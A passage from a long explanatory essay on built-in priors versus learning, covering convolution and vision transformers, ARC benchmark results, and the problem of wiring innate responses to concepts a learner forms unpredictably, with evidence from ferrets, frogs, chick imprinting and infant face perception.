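Marcus had included several of these items in a list of ten things that AI might need from the start. He drew up the list in October 2017 for a debate at New York University with Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks. It included representations of objects, a way to represent places and paths, causality, a capacity for cost-benefit analysis, and translational invariance, which means recognising a pattern wherever it occurs. When the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, pressed LeCun on the list, LeCun answered that none of the ten needed to be innate.

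Translational invariance is a problem for that answer, because convolution builds it in, or nearly so. Marcus points out that LeCun's own 1989 paper on convolution started from the premise that a network can't generalise well on real problems without some built-in knowledge of the task. Convolution excludes almost everything a fully connected layer could compute, although a defender of LeCun could reply that it takes only a few lines of code and contains no information about what is in the pictures. The length of the code is a poor measure of how much a prior rules out. If every pixel of a 28-by-28 image connects to every unit of an equally large layer, the layer has 614,656 separate weights, while a convolutional layer that slides one 3-by-3 filter over the same image has 9.

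Marcus's main example is DeepMind's family of programs including AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which have built-in rules, convolution and tree search. He compares them with the program DeepMind trained on Atari video games in 2015, which had no rules, no tree search and no game-specific representation beyond the pixels, the score and the joystick moves. Marcus infers that the Go programs owe part of their strength to the extra structure. His inference depends on the assumption that the Atari program would have failed at Go. He suspects that DeepMind tried it and didn't report the failure, but he gives no evidence.

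He also argues that the structure limits the programs. A person who plays Go can move to a board of another size or learn a new game from its rules, while AlphaZero needed its programmers to supply the rules and the shape of the board for each game. In 2019, DeepMind removed part of this restriction with MuZero, which learned its own model of how each game works. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and also played Atari games. But MuZero still had a built-in tree search, and a version without search learned the Atari game Ms. Pacman more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

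Marcus and Sutton each count tree search as evidence for their own side, Marcus because he considers it innate machinery and Sutton because he considers search one of the two general methods that scale with computing power. They hardly disagree about what AlphaZero contains. They disagree mainly about objects, causality and the other items on the list that describe the world, and AlphaZero is weak evidence about those because a Go board contains so little of the world. Marcus admits that his positive case is the weaker part of his argument. As far as he knew, nobody had searched systematically for the innate knowledge that helps most across a broad range of problems.

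### Convolutional networks and transformers

Image recognition offers a more direct test, because researchers can train one network with convolution and one without it on the same pictures. The one without it is usually a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer takes its input as a series of pieces and learns how strongly each piece should influence each of the others. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into small squares and gave these to a transformer in place of words. Their vision transformer had almost no built-in knowledge of two-dimensional space. Each square came with a position marker, but the markers carried no information about rows and columns until the network learned it during training.

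Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers and convolutional networks on subsets of a collection of about 300 million labelled images. A small transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that needed about as much computing when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more. A larger pair of networks showed the same reversal. The researchers concluded that large-scale training matters more than inductive bias.

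The trained transformers had learned much of what convolution builds in. Nearby squares had similar position markers, and the pattern of markers showed the rows and columns of the image. Some parts of the early layers combined information only from nearby squares. Hand-designed markers that included the two-dimensional layout did not improve the results. According to Wilson, a trained vision transformer can respond more consistently to shifted images than a convolutional network, because the way convolutional networks sample an image slightly breaks their built-in symmetry.

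Later comparisons don't support the conclusion many researchers drew from the reversal, that convolution becomes a handicap with enough data. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reported that well-designed convolutional networks matched or outperformed transformers of similar size after training on large datasets. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images and compared their scores on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with published scores for transformers. The comparison uses estimated computing times for the transformers.

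| Network | Type | Computing time (thousand core-hours) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

The two groups of networks weren't compared under identical conditions. The transformers had trained on a different version of the image collection, and the convolutional networks had been tuned for the chips used in the comparison. Smith and colleagues think their result reinforces the bitter lesson, because computing power and data mattered more than the choice between sensible designs. The result also counts against Sutton's claim about plateaus, since convolution was no longer necessary at this scale but didn't hurt performance.

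By 2025, researchers were often combining transformers and convolutional networks. For *DINOv3* (2025), they trained a transformer with 7 billion parameters, then trained much smaller convolutional networks to reproduce what it had learned. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), a convolutional network performed best in all seven comparisons on chest X-rays. In six of them it had started from DINOv3 weights, so part of its skill came from a transformer. With images 512 pixels wide, its lead over the matching transformer was at most one point.

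In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*, Graemer and Di Caprio (2026) separated the effect of a network's design from that of pretraining. They trained networks to distinguish cell types in microscope images, starting from either random weights or weights pretrained on other images.

| Network | Random start | Pretrained start |
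| --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNet-B5 (convolutional) | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 87.8% | 90.5% |

Pretraining added about three points to either design, while the two designs differed by less than one point. A small convolutional network with pretraining scored 90.0%, beating the much larger one without it. The comparison covers only one dataset, but it is unusually well controlled.

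Convolution still helps when images are scarce, and a network without convolution in its own design can now get that help from a network that has it. *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation* (2026) uses a convolutional network to teach a transformer that has little data. Without the teacher, training failed to converge. The benefit collapsed when the researchers scrambled the positions in the teacher's output, so the useful part was information about where things are in the image.

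### Stating a test's priors openly

A high score can come from skilful learning, built-in knowledge or a great deal of practice, and you can't tell which from the score alone. The AI researcher François Chollet therefore argued in 2019 that any comparison of how well people and machines learn must control for what they knew beforehand. He proposed that a test should state which priors it assumes, and that its tasks should need no other knowledge. In terms of the bound, every contestant in a fair test of learning starts with roughly the same *P*(*h*).

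Chollet's own test, ARC, consists of puzzles that show a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The assumed priors come from what the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge, the small set of concepts that infants seem to have very early. Chollet's list covers objects that hold together and persist, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and counting, and basic geometry. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces them with small interactive games in which players have to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things.

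| System | Test | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small transformer trained from scratch | ARC-AGI-1 | 44% |
| The same transformer | ARC-AGI-2 | 7% |
| 2025 competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% |
| Fields Model, 2026 competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |
| Tufa Labs, 2026 competition winner | ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra with a provider adapter | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% |

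Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the competition results, released on 4 December 2026, and also reports a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with an adapter. The lower score for GPT-6 Astra is from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the higher one is from an October 2026 report by EconoTimes. The software around a model clearly makes a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on these simple games even though it had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Its scores tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history as it played.

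Chollet's proposal makes the test's priors explicit, but it can't remove the priors that contestants bring. The strongest systems start from language models, which have learned from enormous amounts of human writing about objects, counting, games and puzzles. The transformer trained from scratch is much closer to what Chollet had in mind. Vakde trained it in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only ARC puzzles (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*). Its 7% on ARC-AGI-2 suggests that a large part of the winners' 91.25% came from knowledge they already had. The comparison is only suggestive because the systems also differ in size, method and computing power.

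### Systems trained on human text

Language models could be the bitter lesson's greatest success or an exception to it. Nobody wrote grammar or facts about the world into them by hand, and they improved mainly through more computing power and data, but the data came from people. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton described them as a way both to use massive computation and to put in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

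His main objection was that language models learn to predict what a person would say instead of learning from experience, as an animal does when it acts, sees what happens and adjusts. He also denied that predicting the next word is a real goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. He argued that without a goal no action is right or wrong, so a model has nothing to learn from while people use it.

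This describes the first stage of training well but is too strong for current systems. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built around an openly available language model. In each ARC-AGI-3 game, the agent tries a few actions to test a guess about the rules. It then writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code into files that it can consult later. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training its weights on the test games. This is learning from experience in the ordinary sense, even though the agent stores what it learns in its notes. One of Frieder's selected entries for each test also used weights trained by reinforcement learning, which is Sutton's field.

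Sutton's view of where the ability comes from is better supported. A system that can guess the rules of a strange game after a few moves has a very good prior over games, and it got that prior from human text. If Zador is right, animals get theirs largely from their genes. *The Bitter Lesson* advised against writing such priors by hand, and the recent successes are strong evidence that programmers don't have to. They are little evidence that a system could do without human knowledge, or that it could learn as much from a child's share of experience. They also bear on Marcus's question of whether objects and causality must be innate, because they show that a network can learn to handle both well without anyone building them in, provided it has far more data than any infant gets.

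### Knowing the world and knowing what to do

Convolution, core knowledge and the rules of Go are priors about the world. Observations provide evidence about them, so a learner with enough data can discover them, or correct them when they are wrong, as the vision transformers learned rows and columns. But observing the world doesn't by itself provide evidence for or against a prior about what to do.

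Bayes' rule makes the difference exact. Suppose a household robot starts with odds of 9 to 1 that it should stop for children rather than keep going. It then watches a million films of children running through kitchens. Each film is equally probable whether the robot ought to stop or keep going, so each one multiplies the odds by 1. After a million films, the robot can predict what children will do extremely well, but its odds are still 9 to 1. By contrast, in the earlier example of the two learners and the unknown bird, three quiet passes brought odds of 9 to 1 down to about 1 to 7.

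Data about people contain plenty of evidence about what they want. A robot that sees parents shout whenever a machine rolls towards a toddler could work out that it ought to stop, but only if it already takes the parents' wishes as a guide to its own behaviour. Otherwise, it learns only how parents react. The designer can replace a long list of instructions with a single general one, such as doing what people would approve of, and leave the details to learning. But the designer still has to supply some instruction about what to do. Similarly, language models train on text that records both kind and cruel behaviour, and developers use later training to settle which a model should show.

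None of Sutton's examples tests whether designers must build in a learner's goal, because in all of them people had fixed the goal beforehand. Chess programs discovered how to win, but their programmers had chosen winning as the goal. Speech recognisers learned from recordings that people had already labelled with the right words. *The Bitter Lesson* therefore argues about the means to a goal, and someone can accept all of it and still think that designers must build the goal in.

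Some built-in reactions are only means to an end, and data can make them unnecessary. A robot that loses points for every collision can learn to brake in time without a bumper switch, although it can't learn that collisions should be penalised. The designer still may not want to wait for the robot to learn. Marcus gives the example of a baby ibex on a cliff, which would risk its life many times if it learned by trial and error. The robot's mistakes would similarly endanger the child. With a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ on the right rule, 199 encounters guarantee only that the robot will be wrong in at most one case out of 20. Bringing that down to one in 1,000 would take about 9,930 encounters.

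## When the designer does not know how inputs will be represented

To make a household robot stop for children from its first day, a designer has to connect the stopping to something inside the robot. But a robot that forms its own concepts has no concept of a child before training, and nobody can say in advance where in its network that concept will appear. In *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024) named this difficulty and asked how a designer can build in a response to something without knowing which inputs or internal activity will signal it.

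Pickett and colleagues give the example of a beaver that people raised in their house from infancy. Without being taught, it built a kind of dam out of household objects. One possible explanation is that a beaver's brain contains a dam-building module, wired all the way from the eyes and ears to the muscles. Pickett and colleagues point out that such a module would presumably fail if somebody rerouted the beaver's optic nerve to its auditory cortex, or scrambled the order of the fibres in the nerve. The module would also have to specify actions, but the house contained no branches or mud.

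The anecdote is weak evidence about how beavers work. This beaver had ordinary eyes, connected in the ordinary way, and a crude urge to push loose objects into gaps might be enough to produce an indoor dam. But the anecdote illustrates the kind of drive a designer might want, one specific enough for people to recognise as dam building and abstract enough to work with whatever objects are available.

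The equivalent in engineering would be a module that gives any robot a drive to pick up trash. Its designer doesn't know whether the robot will sense trash as a patch of colour, an echo or a smell, and nobody will label examples once the robot is working. Pickett and colleagues assume that the designer does know something about how the world behaves, since this is much the same whichever sensors a robot has. Matching the module's concepts to the wrong things could be worse than finding no match, and they mention a robot that mistakes a dog for trash and throwing away for picking up.

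### Unknown sensor lines and unknown concepts

The designer of the trash module doesn't know what each sensor line will carry, or where in the learner the concept of trash will form. A designer can face either problem without the other.

| | The response needs no learned concept | The response needs a learned concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Sensor lines known** | A bumper switch that cuts the motor | A robot with a familiar camera that should stop for children |
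| **Sensor lines unknown** | The same switch, plugged into one of many unlabelled sockets | A trash module that has to work in any robot |

A camera with 28 rows and 28 columns of pixels sends 784 numbers, which could arrive in 784! different orders, or about 10¹⁹³⁰. A built-in edge detector compares each pixel with its neighbours. If the numbers arrive in an unknown order, it compares pixels from all over the picture, and its output is useless. A convolutional layer has the same problem. But a network whose first layer connects every input to every unit with random weights learns shuffled pictures as well as ordinary ones on average, provided the order stays the same, because it starts with no information about the order.

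Most designers can avoid the problem of unknown sensor lines, since the manufacturer knows which cable comes from the camera. Finding out where a concept will form in the learner is harder, because designers can't work it out from the cable labels.

### Reordering the hidden units

The networks that Pickett and colleagues trained are small enough to show exactly why. Each has a hidden layer of 64 units between its inputs and its outputs. Hidden unit *i* computes

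*h*ᵢ = max(0, Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ),

where the *x*ⱼ are the inputs, the *w*ᵢⱼ are the unit's incoming weights, and *b*ᵢ is a constant that training also adjusts. Each output *k* depends on the hidden layer only through the sum Σᵢ *v*ₖᵢ*h*ᵢ, where the *v*ₖᵢ are the outgoing weights.

Suppose we swap units 3 and 17, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it. The sum now has the same 64 terms in a different order, so the outputs are the same for every input. This works for any reordering, and 64 units have 64 × 63 × … × 1 = 64! orders, or about 10⁸⁹.

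A concept's location is unpredictable because the hidden units have so many possible orders and, with an ordinary random start, training is equally likely to produce any of them. The programmer draws every hidden unit's weights from the same distribution, and the learning rule treats the units alike. A start with units 3 and 17 swapped was therefore just as likely as the actual start, and would have led to the same trained network with those two units swapped. If exactly one unit comes to signal trash, a response wired beforehand to unit 17 has a 1 in 64 chance of being connected to the right unit. If the signal is a pattern across five units, there are about 7.6 million possible sets of five.

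Even if the designer found the right unit, they wouldn't know how much activity should count as "trash", because doubling a unit's incoming weights and its constant while halving its outgoing weights doubles its activity but leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Two trained networks may also differ in more than the order and scale of their units. For example, one might have a unit for trash where the other has separate units for paper and for bottles. However, Pickett and colleagues cite some evidence that networks trained on the same data end up alike apart from the order of their units.

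A designer can remove the symmetry by treating one unit differently from the start, for example by fixing its incoming weights or connecting it to only a few sensors, but this limits what the unit can learn. Output units with known meanings, like those of the digit networks, require someone to label the examples.

### Rewired ferrets and rotated eyes

Mriganka Sur and other researchers operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory thalamus, which normally passes signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, light activated their auditory cortex. Cells there responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the connections within the area had come to resemble those of the visual cortex.

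The ferrets could also use these signals. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes a later experiment in which rewired ferrets learned to respond differently to lights and sounds. Destroying the normal visual pathway did not significantly change how well they detected lights on the affected side. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex greatly reduced their detection of lights but not of sounds.

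Makin and Krakauer interpret this result narrowly. Telling a light from a sound only requires detecting the light, so the experiment doesn't show that the ferrets used the cells' preferences for particular angles. The auditory and visual cortex also share much of their basic circuitry, and it is unclear whether the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently, could have done the same. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* (Pallas, 2017) reports that the map of sound frequencies in the rewired cortex had almost disappeared, and that its cells responded less selectively to frequency and needed louder sounds to respond.

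So at least some of the cortex can adapt, though imperfectly, to a kind of input it would never normally receive. A built-in circuit that relied on finding sounds at a given place in the auditory cortex would have done much worse, because it would have reacted to signals about light as if they were sounds.

Roger Sperry's experiments in the 1940s show this kind of failure in an animal. Sperry cut a frog's optic nerve, turned the eye upside down and let the nerve grow back. The fibres returned to their original targets in the optic tectum, the frog's counterpart of the mouse's superior colliculus. Each target now received the wrong part of the scene, so the frog misjudged the position of objects by 180 degrees and would strike downwards at a fly overhead.

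Sperry concluded that nerve cells carry chemical labels that match them to their targets. *Revisiting chemoaffinity theory* describes the molecules that biologists later found to act as these labels. Eph receptors vary in concentration across the retina, and the ephrins that bind to them vary across the tectum, so the amount of receptor on a fibre works like a coordinate. Genes can therefore guide thousands of fibres to predictable places.

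Accounts differ on whether frogs can unlearn the error. *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche* describes the inverted vision as lasting indefinitely and impossible to correct by training, and *Primary sensory map formations reflect unique needs and molecular cues* also says that activity can't correct the map. Pallas writes that frogs do eventually correct it, but the studies cited next to that claim are about *Xenopus* tadpoles, which realign a different set of connections, those for binocular vision. These studies show that some wiring can adjust after an eye rotates, but they are weak evidence that Sperry's frogs would have learned to aim.

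A tadpole's nervous system can make some use of an eye in an unusual place. *Serotonergic stimulation induces nerve growth and promotes visual learning* describes an experiment on blinded tadpoles with an eye grafted towards the rear of the body. When a drug encouraged nerves to grow from the graft, 57% of the tadpoles followed a rotating pattern, compared with 38% of blinded tadpoles and 80% of normal ones. Evolution can't have produced a fixed circuit for an eye in that position, so some more flexible process must have used its signals.

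### Problems with similar names

Several older problems also concern the link between concepts and the world. The best known is the symbol grounding problem, which is how the symbols inside a system come to mean anything. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed it in 1990, and his answer, according to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), was that symbols get their meaning from a direct link to perception. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) extends the question to neural networks, which use lists of numbers in place of symbols.

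A designer who must wire in a robot's response to trash before training does not know which internal activity will come to represent trash. Solving Harnad's symbol grounding problem would not change this. After training, the robot's concept of trash may be firmly linked to real trash through its cameras, but the designer had to choose which activity to connect to the response before that link existed.

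Byrnes also calls the designer's difficulty a symbol grounding problem, which is why the names overlap. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he imagines his acquaintance Rita making a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. He understands the remark through learned concepts of Rita, politics and conversation. This understanding must somehow reach an innate circuit, probably in the hypothalamus or brainstem, that makes people want others to like and admire them. Byrnes says learning alone doesn't explain the connection, because something would first have to supply the right answers for the brain to learn from.

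An ontological crisis, as Peter de Blanc described it in 2011, happens to an agent that already has a working goal. Suppose a robot's goal is to remove trash, and its model of the world describes trash as a kind of object. If the robot later adopts a better model that contains only atoms, it has to work out what its goal now refers to. In the ungrounded alignment problem, by contrast, the robot has no earlier model in which the goal made sense.

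John Wentworth's pointers problem, from 2020, concerns things people care about but can't observe directly, such as whether a friend is happy. People think about these things using concepts from their own models of the world. Somebody who wants an AI system to care about the same things has to say what those concepts correspond to in the world or in the system's model, and there may be no exact match. Pickett and colleagues assume that the learner will form a suitable concept of trash, and they address how to find it without labels.

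A mismatch between concepts can also mislead a system that tries to learn what people want. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant but doesn't realise she can reach the bakery through an unlocked building. An observer who assumes she knows about the shortcut will conclude she prefers fast food. In their simulations, a program that made this assumption was confidently wrong about the simulated person's preference. A program that also estimated what the person understood inferred the preference correctly, even though the person had gone to the preferred place in only one of three demonstrations. The designer of a built-in response has no such evidence, because they have to act before the learner has any behaviour to observe.

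### Turner's argument about genes

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that evolution faces the same difficulty as a designer. An engineer who wants an AI system to value trees can't write a program before training that will find the system's concept of a tree. Turner thinks that genes are in the same position with human concepts:

1. People learn concepts such as death, and these concepts form at unpredictable places in the brain.
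2. Genes can wire circuits only to predictable places, such as the nerve cells that leave the eye.
3. Genes therefore can't hard-wire a circuit that becomes active when a person thinks about death and stays inactive otherwise.

The same reasoning would apply to a detector for being cheated, having wasted money on a failing project, or meeting somebody of higher status. The argument rules out only a fixed circuit that reads an abstract concept directly. Turner accepts that people fear death and that genes influence what they fear. Genes could also wire a detector for cute faces to the nerve cells that leave the eye, because those cells are in a predictable place.

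Turner concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

- Designers can overcome the problem, and evolution has already done so.
- Evolution has overcome it in a way that designers can't copy.
- Genes can't directly address most of the interesting things that people think about.

Turner favours the third. This would be good news for designers, because human values would then grow out of fairly simple built-in machinery and a great deal of learning, and designers might be able to provide something similar. Turner initially gave less than a 4% chance that genes have a detector for people's thoughts about other people. The estimate for genes reaching several interesting kinds of thought rose to about 8% after a discussion with the researcher Richard Ngo, then later fell to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's warning that calling a behaviour innate explains nothing about how it develops.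 That warning concerns how to study behaviour, so it is weak evidence about which circuits genes can wire.

The three options can also all be true, each for different concepts. Evolution might have found a way to reach a few important concepts but not the others. The first or second option would then hold for those few, and the third for the rest.

The claim that concepts form at unpredictable places is right for the hidden layer of 64 units, where every unit starts out equivalent. It is less certain for the cortex, because genes lay down its large-scale wiring and different areas receive different inputs from the start. The claim that genes can wire circuits only to predictable places has a bigger weakness, because a crude detector on the senses might find a learned concept, or help to form it, using only rough features of the thing it represents, without its location being specified in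 advance. Turner accepts that such methods could work in theory but thinks most of them would fail in practice, as plausible ideas for making AI safe often do.

### Could concepts form in predictable places?

If everyone's concept of a person forms in about the same place, genes might be able to wire a circuit to that place. Turner argued that such a circuit can't explain why people care about each other, because blind people care about others as much as anyone does. Turner believed that the brains of people born blind divide up the work very differently, so a circuit wired to the concept's usual place would miss it.

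The evidence on blindness mostly goes against this reply. Makin and Krakauer argue that the layout of the cortex survives blindness largely intact. For example, an area at the back of the brain that responds to the sight of bodies and body parts also responds when blind people recognise hand shapes by touch. In *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues (2020) played sounds from eight categories to early-blind and sighted people, and showed pictures from the same categories to other sighted people. The sounds produced patterns of activity in "visual" cortex that were organised partly like those for pictures, and the resemblance was closer in the blind group.

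Abstract thought about living things shows a similar overlap. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* compared how blind and sighted people's brains responded to words for animals and places. In both groups, the response to animals overlapped with an area known for responding to people, a concept close to the one in Turner's example. Makin and Krakauer argue against a popular view of the brain, and some of the studies they discuss are open to other interpretations. Still, these studies found blind people's concepts in similar places to sighted people's, not in the radically different places that Turner's argument requires.

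Even if a concept is represented in a similar place in everyone's brain, as faces are, it may have been learned from scratch rather than supplied by genes. According to *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization*, an area on the left side of the brain responds selectively to strings of letters, and responds more strongly to Hebrew words in people who can read Hebrew. Writing is too recent for evolution to have built an area for it. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that newborn macaques lack the areas that respond to faces in adults, which need experience with faces to develop. It argues that such areas come from a general-purpose architecture that organises itself around the animal's experience.

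Byrnes gives a better defence of Turner's conclusion. He accepts that most people's concept of death might be in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even to within a millimetre, but doubts that it uses the same neurons. A single point in a brain scan covers many thousands of neurons, and a circuit connected to all of them would also react to whatever else they signal. The studies of blind people also concern broad categories such as animals, places and body parts. Genes might wire a circuit to the rough location of "living thing", but that wouldn't be enough to detect the thought that somebody is cheating you.

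### Could older circuits supply the link?

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected that Turner had overlooked the circuits that evolved before the cortex. These circuits already handled hunger, danger and reproduction in animals without a cortex, and many of them work through the state of the body. On Kulveit's view, newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting signals from inside the body, such as a racing heart. The concepts they learn therefore become connected to the older circuits while forming, so genes don't have to specify how to find those concepts afterwards. Kulveit's example is that just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the body's fear response.

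Turner agreed that the original argument should have discussed these older circuits, and expected that some of this happens. But Turner asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts, and didn't see how signals from the body would make love for one's family easier to build in.

Their disagreement is partly about the word "directly". Signals from the body arrive at fixed locations, and the brain learns which concepts predict them. No gene needs to specify where the concept of an armed stranger will form, so Turner can accept Kulveit's mechanism and still hold that genes don't access the concept directly. Kulveit also thinks it is unclear whether this mechanism counts as direct. For a designer, whether the connection forms reliably matters more than whether it is called direct.

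That depends on what first triggers the body's response. A person who has felt fear near an armed stranger can learn to predict the fear and then feel it at the mere thought. Someone who has never met or heard of such a danger has nothing to learn from unless a built-in trigger, such as a reaction to sudden loud noises, produces the fear the first time. People can't learn to fear death by dying, but Kulveit's mechanism could connect death to pain, illness and other people's distress. The fear of death may consist entirely of these connections, but the mechanism doesn't show that genes specify a fear of death itself.

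### Does it matter that values are heritable?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that people's values are heritable, including political and religious ones. Heritability is the share of the variation between people in a population that goes with genetic differences. Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 human traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 49%. Political values are about 40% heritable. For many traits heritability also rises with age, which Miller considers the opposite of what Turner's view predicts. If genes supplied only a few simple drives at birth and experience supplied the rest, the influence of genes should fade with age.

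Byrnes finds the rise unsurprising. He suggests that people inherit reward systems that differ in what feels good or bad, and that they gradually find the ideas and ways of life that suit them. In his example, Alice has a built-in leaning towards authoritarian ideas but never hears any during her sheltered childhood. When she hears them as an adult, they appeal to her more than they would to most people. The reward system can also change with age, as it does at puberty.

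On this account, genes don't need to refer to the things people end up valuing. Byrnes likes a certain brand of chocolate, a certain river and one of his neighbours, and he points out that nobody would expect to find a gene for each. He guesses that describing the built-in reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

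Heritability is a poor guide to what genes build. The number of fingers on a person's hands has low heritability, because most people with fewer than ten have lost some in accidents, yet genes direct the growth of fingers in everybody. A trait can also be heritable without having a dedicated circuit. Miller's list of heritable political traits includes voter turnout, but elections are too recent for evolution to have produced a circuit that detects them, so genes must influence turnout through something more general, such as sociability or a sense of duty.

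Miller's second objection is that Turner's argument would also rule out the evolution of spines and retinas. Both evolved, although genes have no access to the design of the finished organ. But a spine forms in the same place in every embryo because chemical signals guide its cells there, much as they guide the fibres of a frog's optic nerve. A concept of death depends instead on what a child sees and hears, and some young children have no such concept. The comparison with organs therefore doesn't refute Turner's argument as it applies to anything people have to learn about.

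Miller also says that jumping spiders' extra eyes, which detect predators approaching from behind, in effect encode a fear of death. That reasonably describes what the eyes are for. Turner agrees that evolution shapes animals to avoid being killed, but is asking how a circuit could recognise a thought about death. The spider's eyes can protect it without such a circuit.

One reader of Turner's argument proposed looking for a gene whose only effect is to change how people think about seeking power. Finding one would suggest that genes can control individual concepts, however indirectly. Heritability figures can't provide this evidence, and it would be hard to show that a gene had no other effect. Miller himself notes that each gene tends to influence many traits and that most traits depend on many genes, so researchers may never find such a gene.

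## Simple detectors that teach the learner

Genes can wire a circuit to the eyes, but not to a concept that hasn't formed yet. Similarly, a designer can attach a crude detector to a camera and use its output as labels for the learner to train a better detector of its own. The designer only needs to know where the camera's signals arrive and roughly what the target looks like. Young birds seem to find their mothers in much this way.

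### Imprinting in chicks

Soon after hatching, a chick starts to follow one object, normally its mother, and prefers that object from then on. Biologists call this filial imprinting. The chick needs no reward beyond seeing the object, and most of the learning happens within a sensitive period of a few days.

Chicks favour some objects from the start, especially moving ones. In the 1980s, Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and other researchers found that chicks with almost no visual experience come to prefer a stuffed hen to a jumbled one, apparently because of the arrangement of the head and neck. The preference is crude, since a stuffed duck or polecat worked about as well. Damage to one part of the forebrain impaired chicks' learning about a coloured box but had much less effect on their preference for the hen, which suggests the built-in preference and the learning depend on different circuits.

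What the chick learns is far more exact. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers hatched 35 chicks in the dark and raised each one alone with one virtual object rotating in front of one background on a screen. After five days, the chicks spent 84% of their time near the object when the opposite screen was blank. They also told it apart from an unfamiliar object when the backgrounds and viewing angles were new.

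*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a related experiment in which chicks spent a week seeing an object turn through only 60 degrees. The chicks then recognised it from 11 new ranges of view, even when, pixel by pixel, the new view differed more from the familiar one than the unfamiliar object did. A detector for movement, or for a head and neck, couldn't recognise the object across such changes in view.

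All these chicks had imprinted on the wrong thing, as had the goslings that followed Konrad Lorenz. We would expect such mistakes if a crude detector picks the target and the chick then learns the details. In a farmyard, the large moving thing beside a new chick is nearly always its mother, so a simple detector is good enough. If an experimenter puts something else there during the sensitive period, the chick learns to recognise that just as precisely instead.

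### Newborns and faces

Johnson and the psychologist John Morton proposed a similar two-part account of how babies come to recognise faces. The first part, Conspec, is an innate mechanism that turns a newborn's gaze towards anything with the rough layout of a face, such as three dots in place of two eyes and a mouth. The second, Conlern, is a system in the cortex that learns about faces, helped by Conspec, which keeps bringing them into view.

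Several findings fit this account. Newborns turn their eyes and head further to follow a moving face-like pattern than a scrambled one. This tracking fades in the second month, at about the age when Johnson and Morton expected the cortex to take over. Later in infancy, according to *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults*, the early bias develops into a preference for real faces over things that resemble them. The monkeys that preferred faces without ever having seen one are evidence that the early bias is innate, and the newborn macaques that lacked face areas in the cortex are evidence that the cortex takes over later.

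The main objection is that the first part may have nothing to do with faces. Francesca Simion, Chiara Turati and other psychologists found that newborns prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, even when the patterns look nothing like a face. Studies of babies before birth haven't settled the question, since one found stronger responses to face-like patterns in the last three months of pregnancy but critics dispute its methods. *I like the way you move* describes a similar disagreement about why infants attend to the way animals move. Some researchers credit a built-in mechanism specific to living things, and others credit general preferences that learning builds on.

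This dispute matters less to a designer than to a psychologist. A bias towards top-heavy patterns will bring faces into view about as well as a true face detector, as long as faces are the top-heavy patterns that a baby most often sees up close. The bias would be riskier in a house with many other top-heavy objects, such as lamps.

Conspec only influences what the baby looks at. That could help the baby form a concept of faces, but something else has to connect that concept to a built-in reaction.

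### From a crude detector to a learned one

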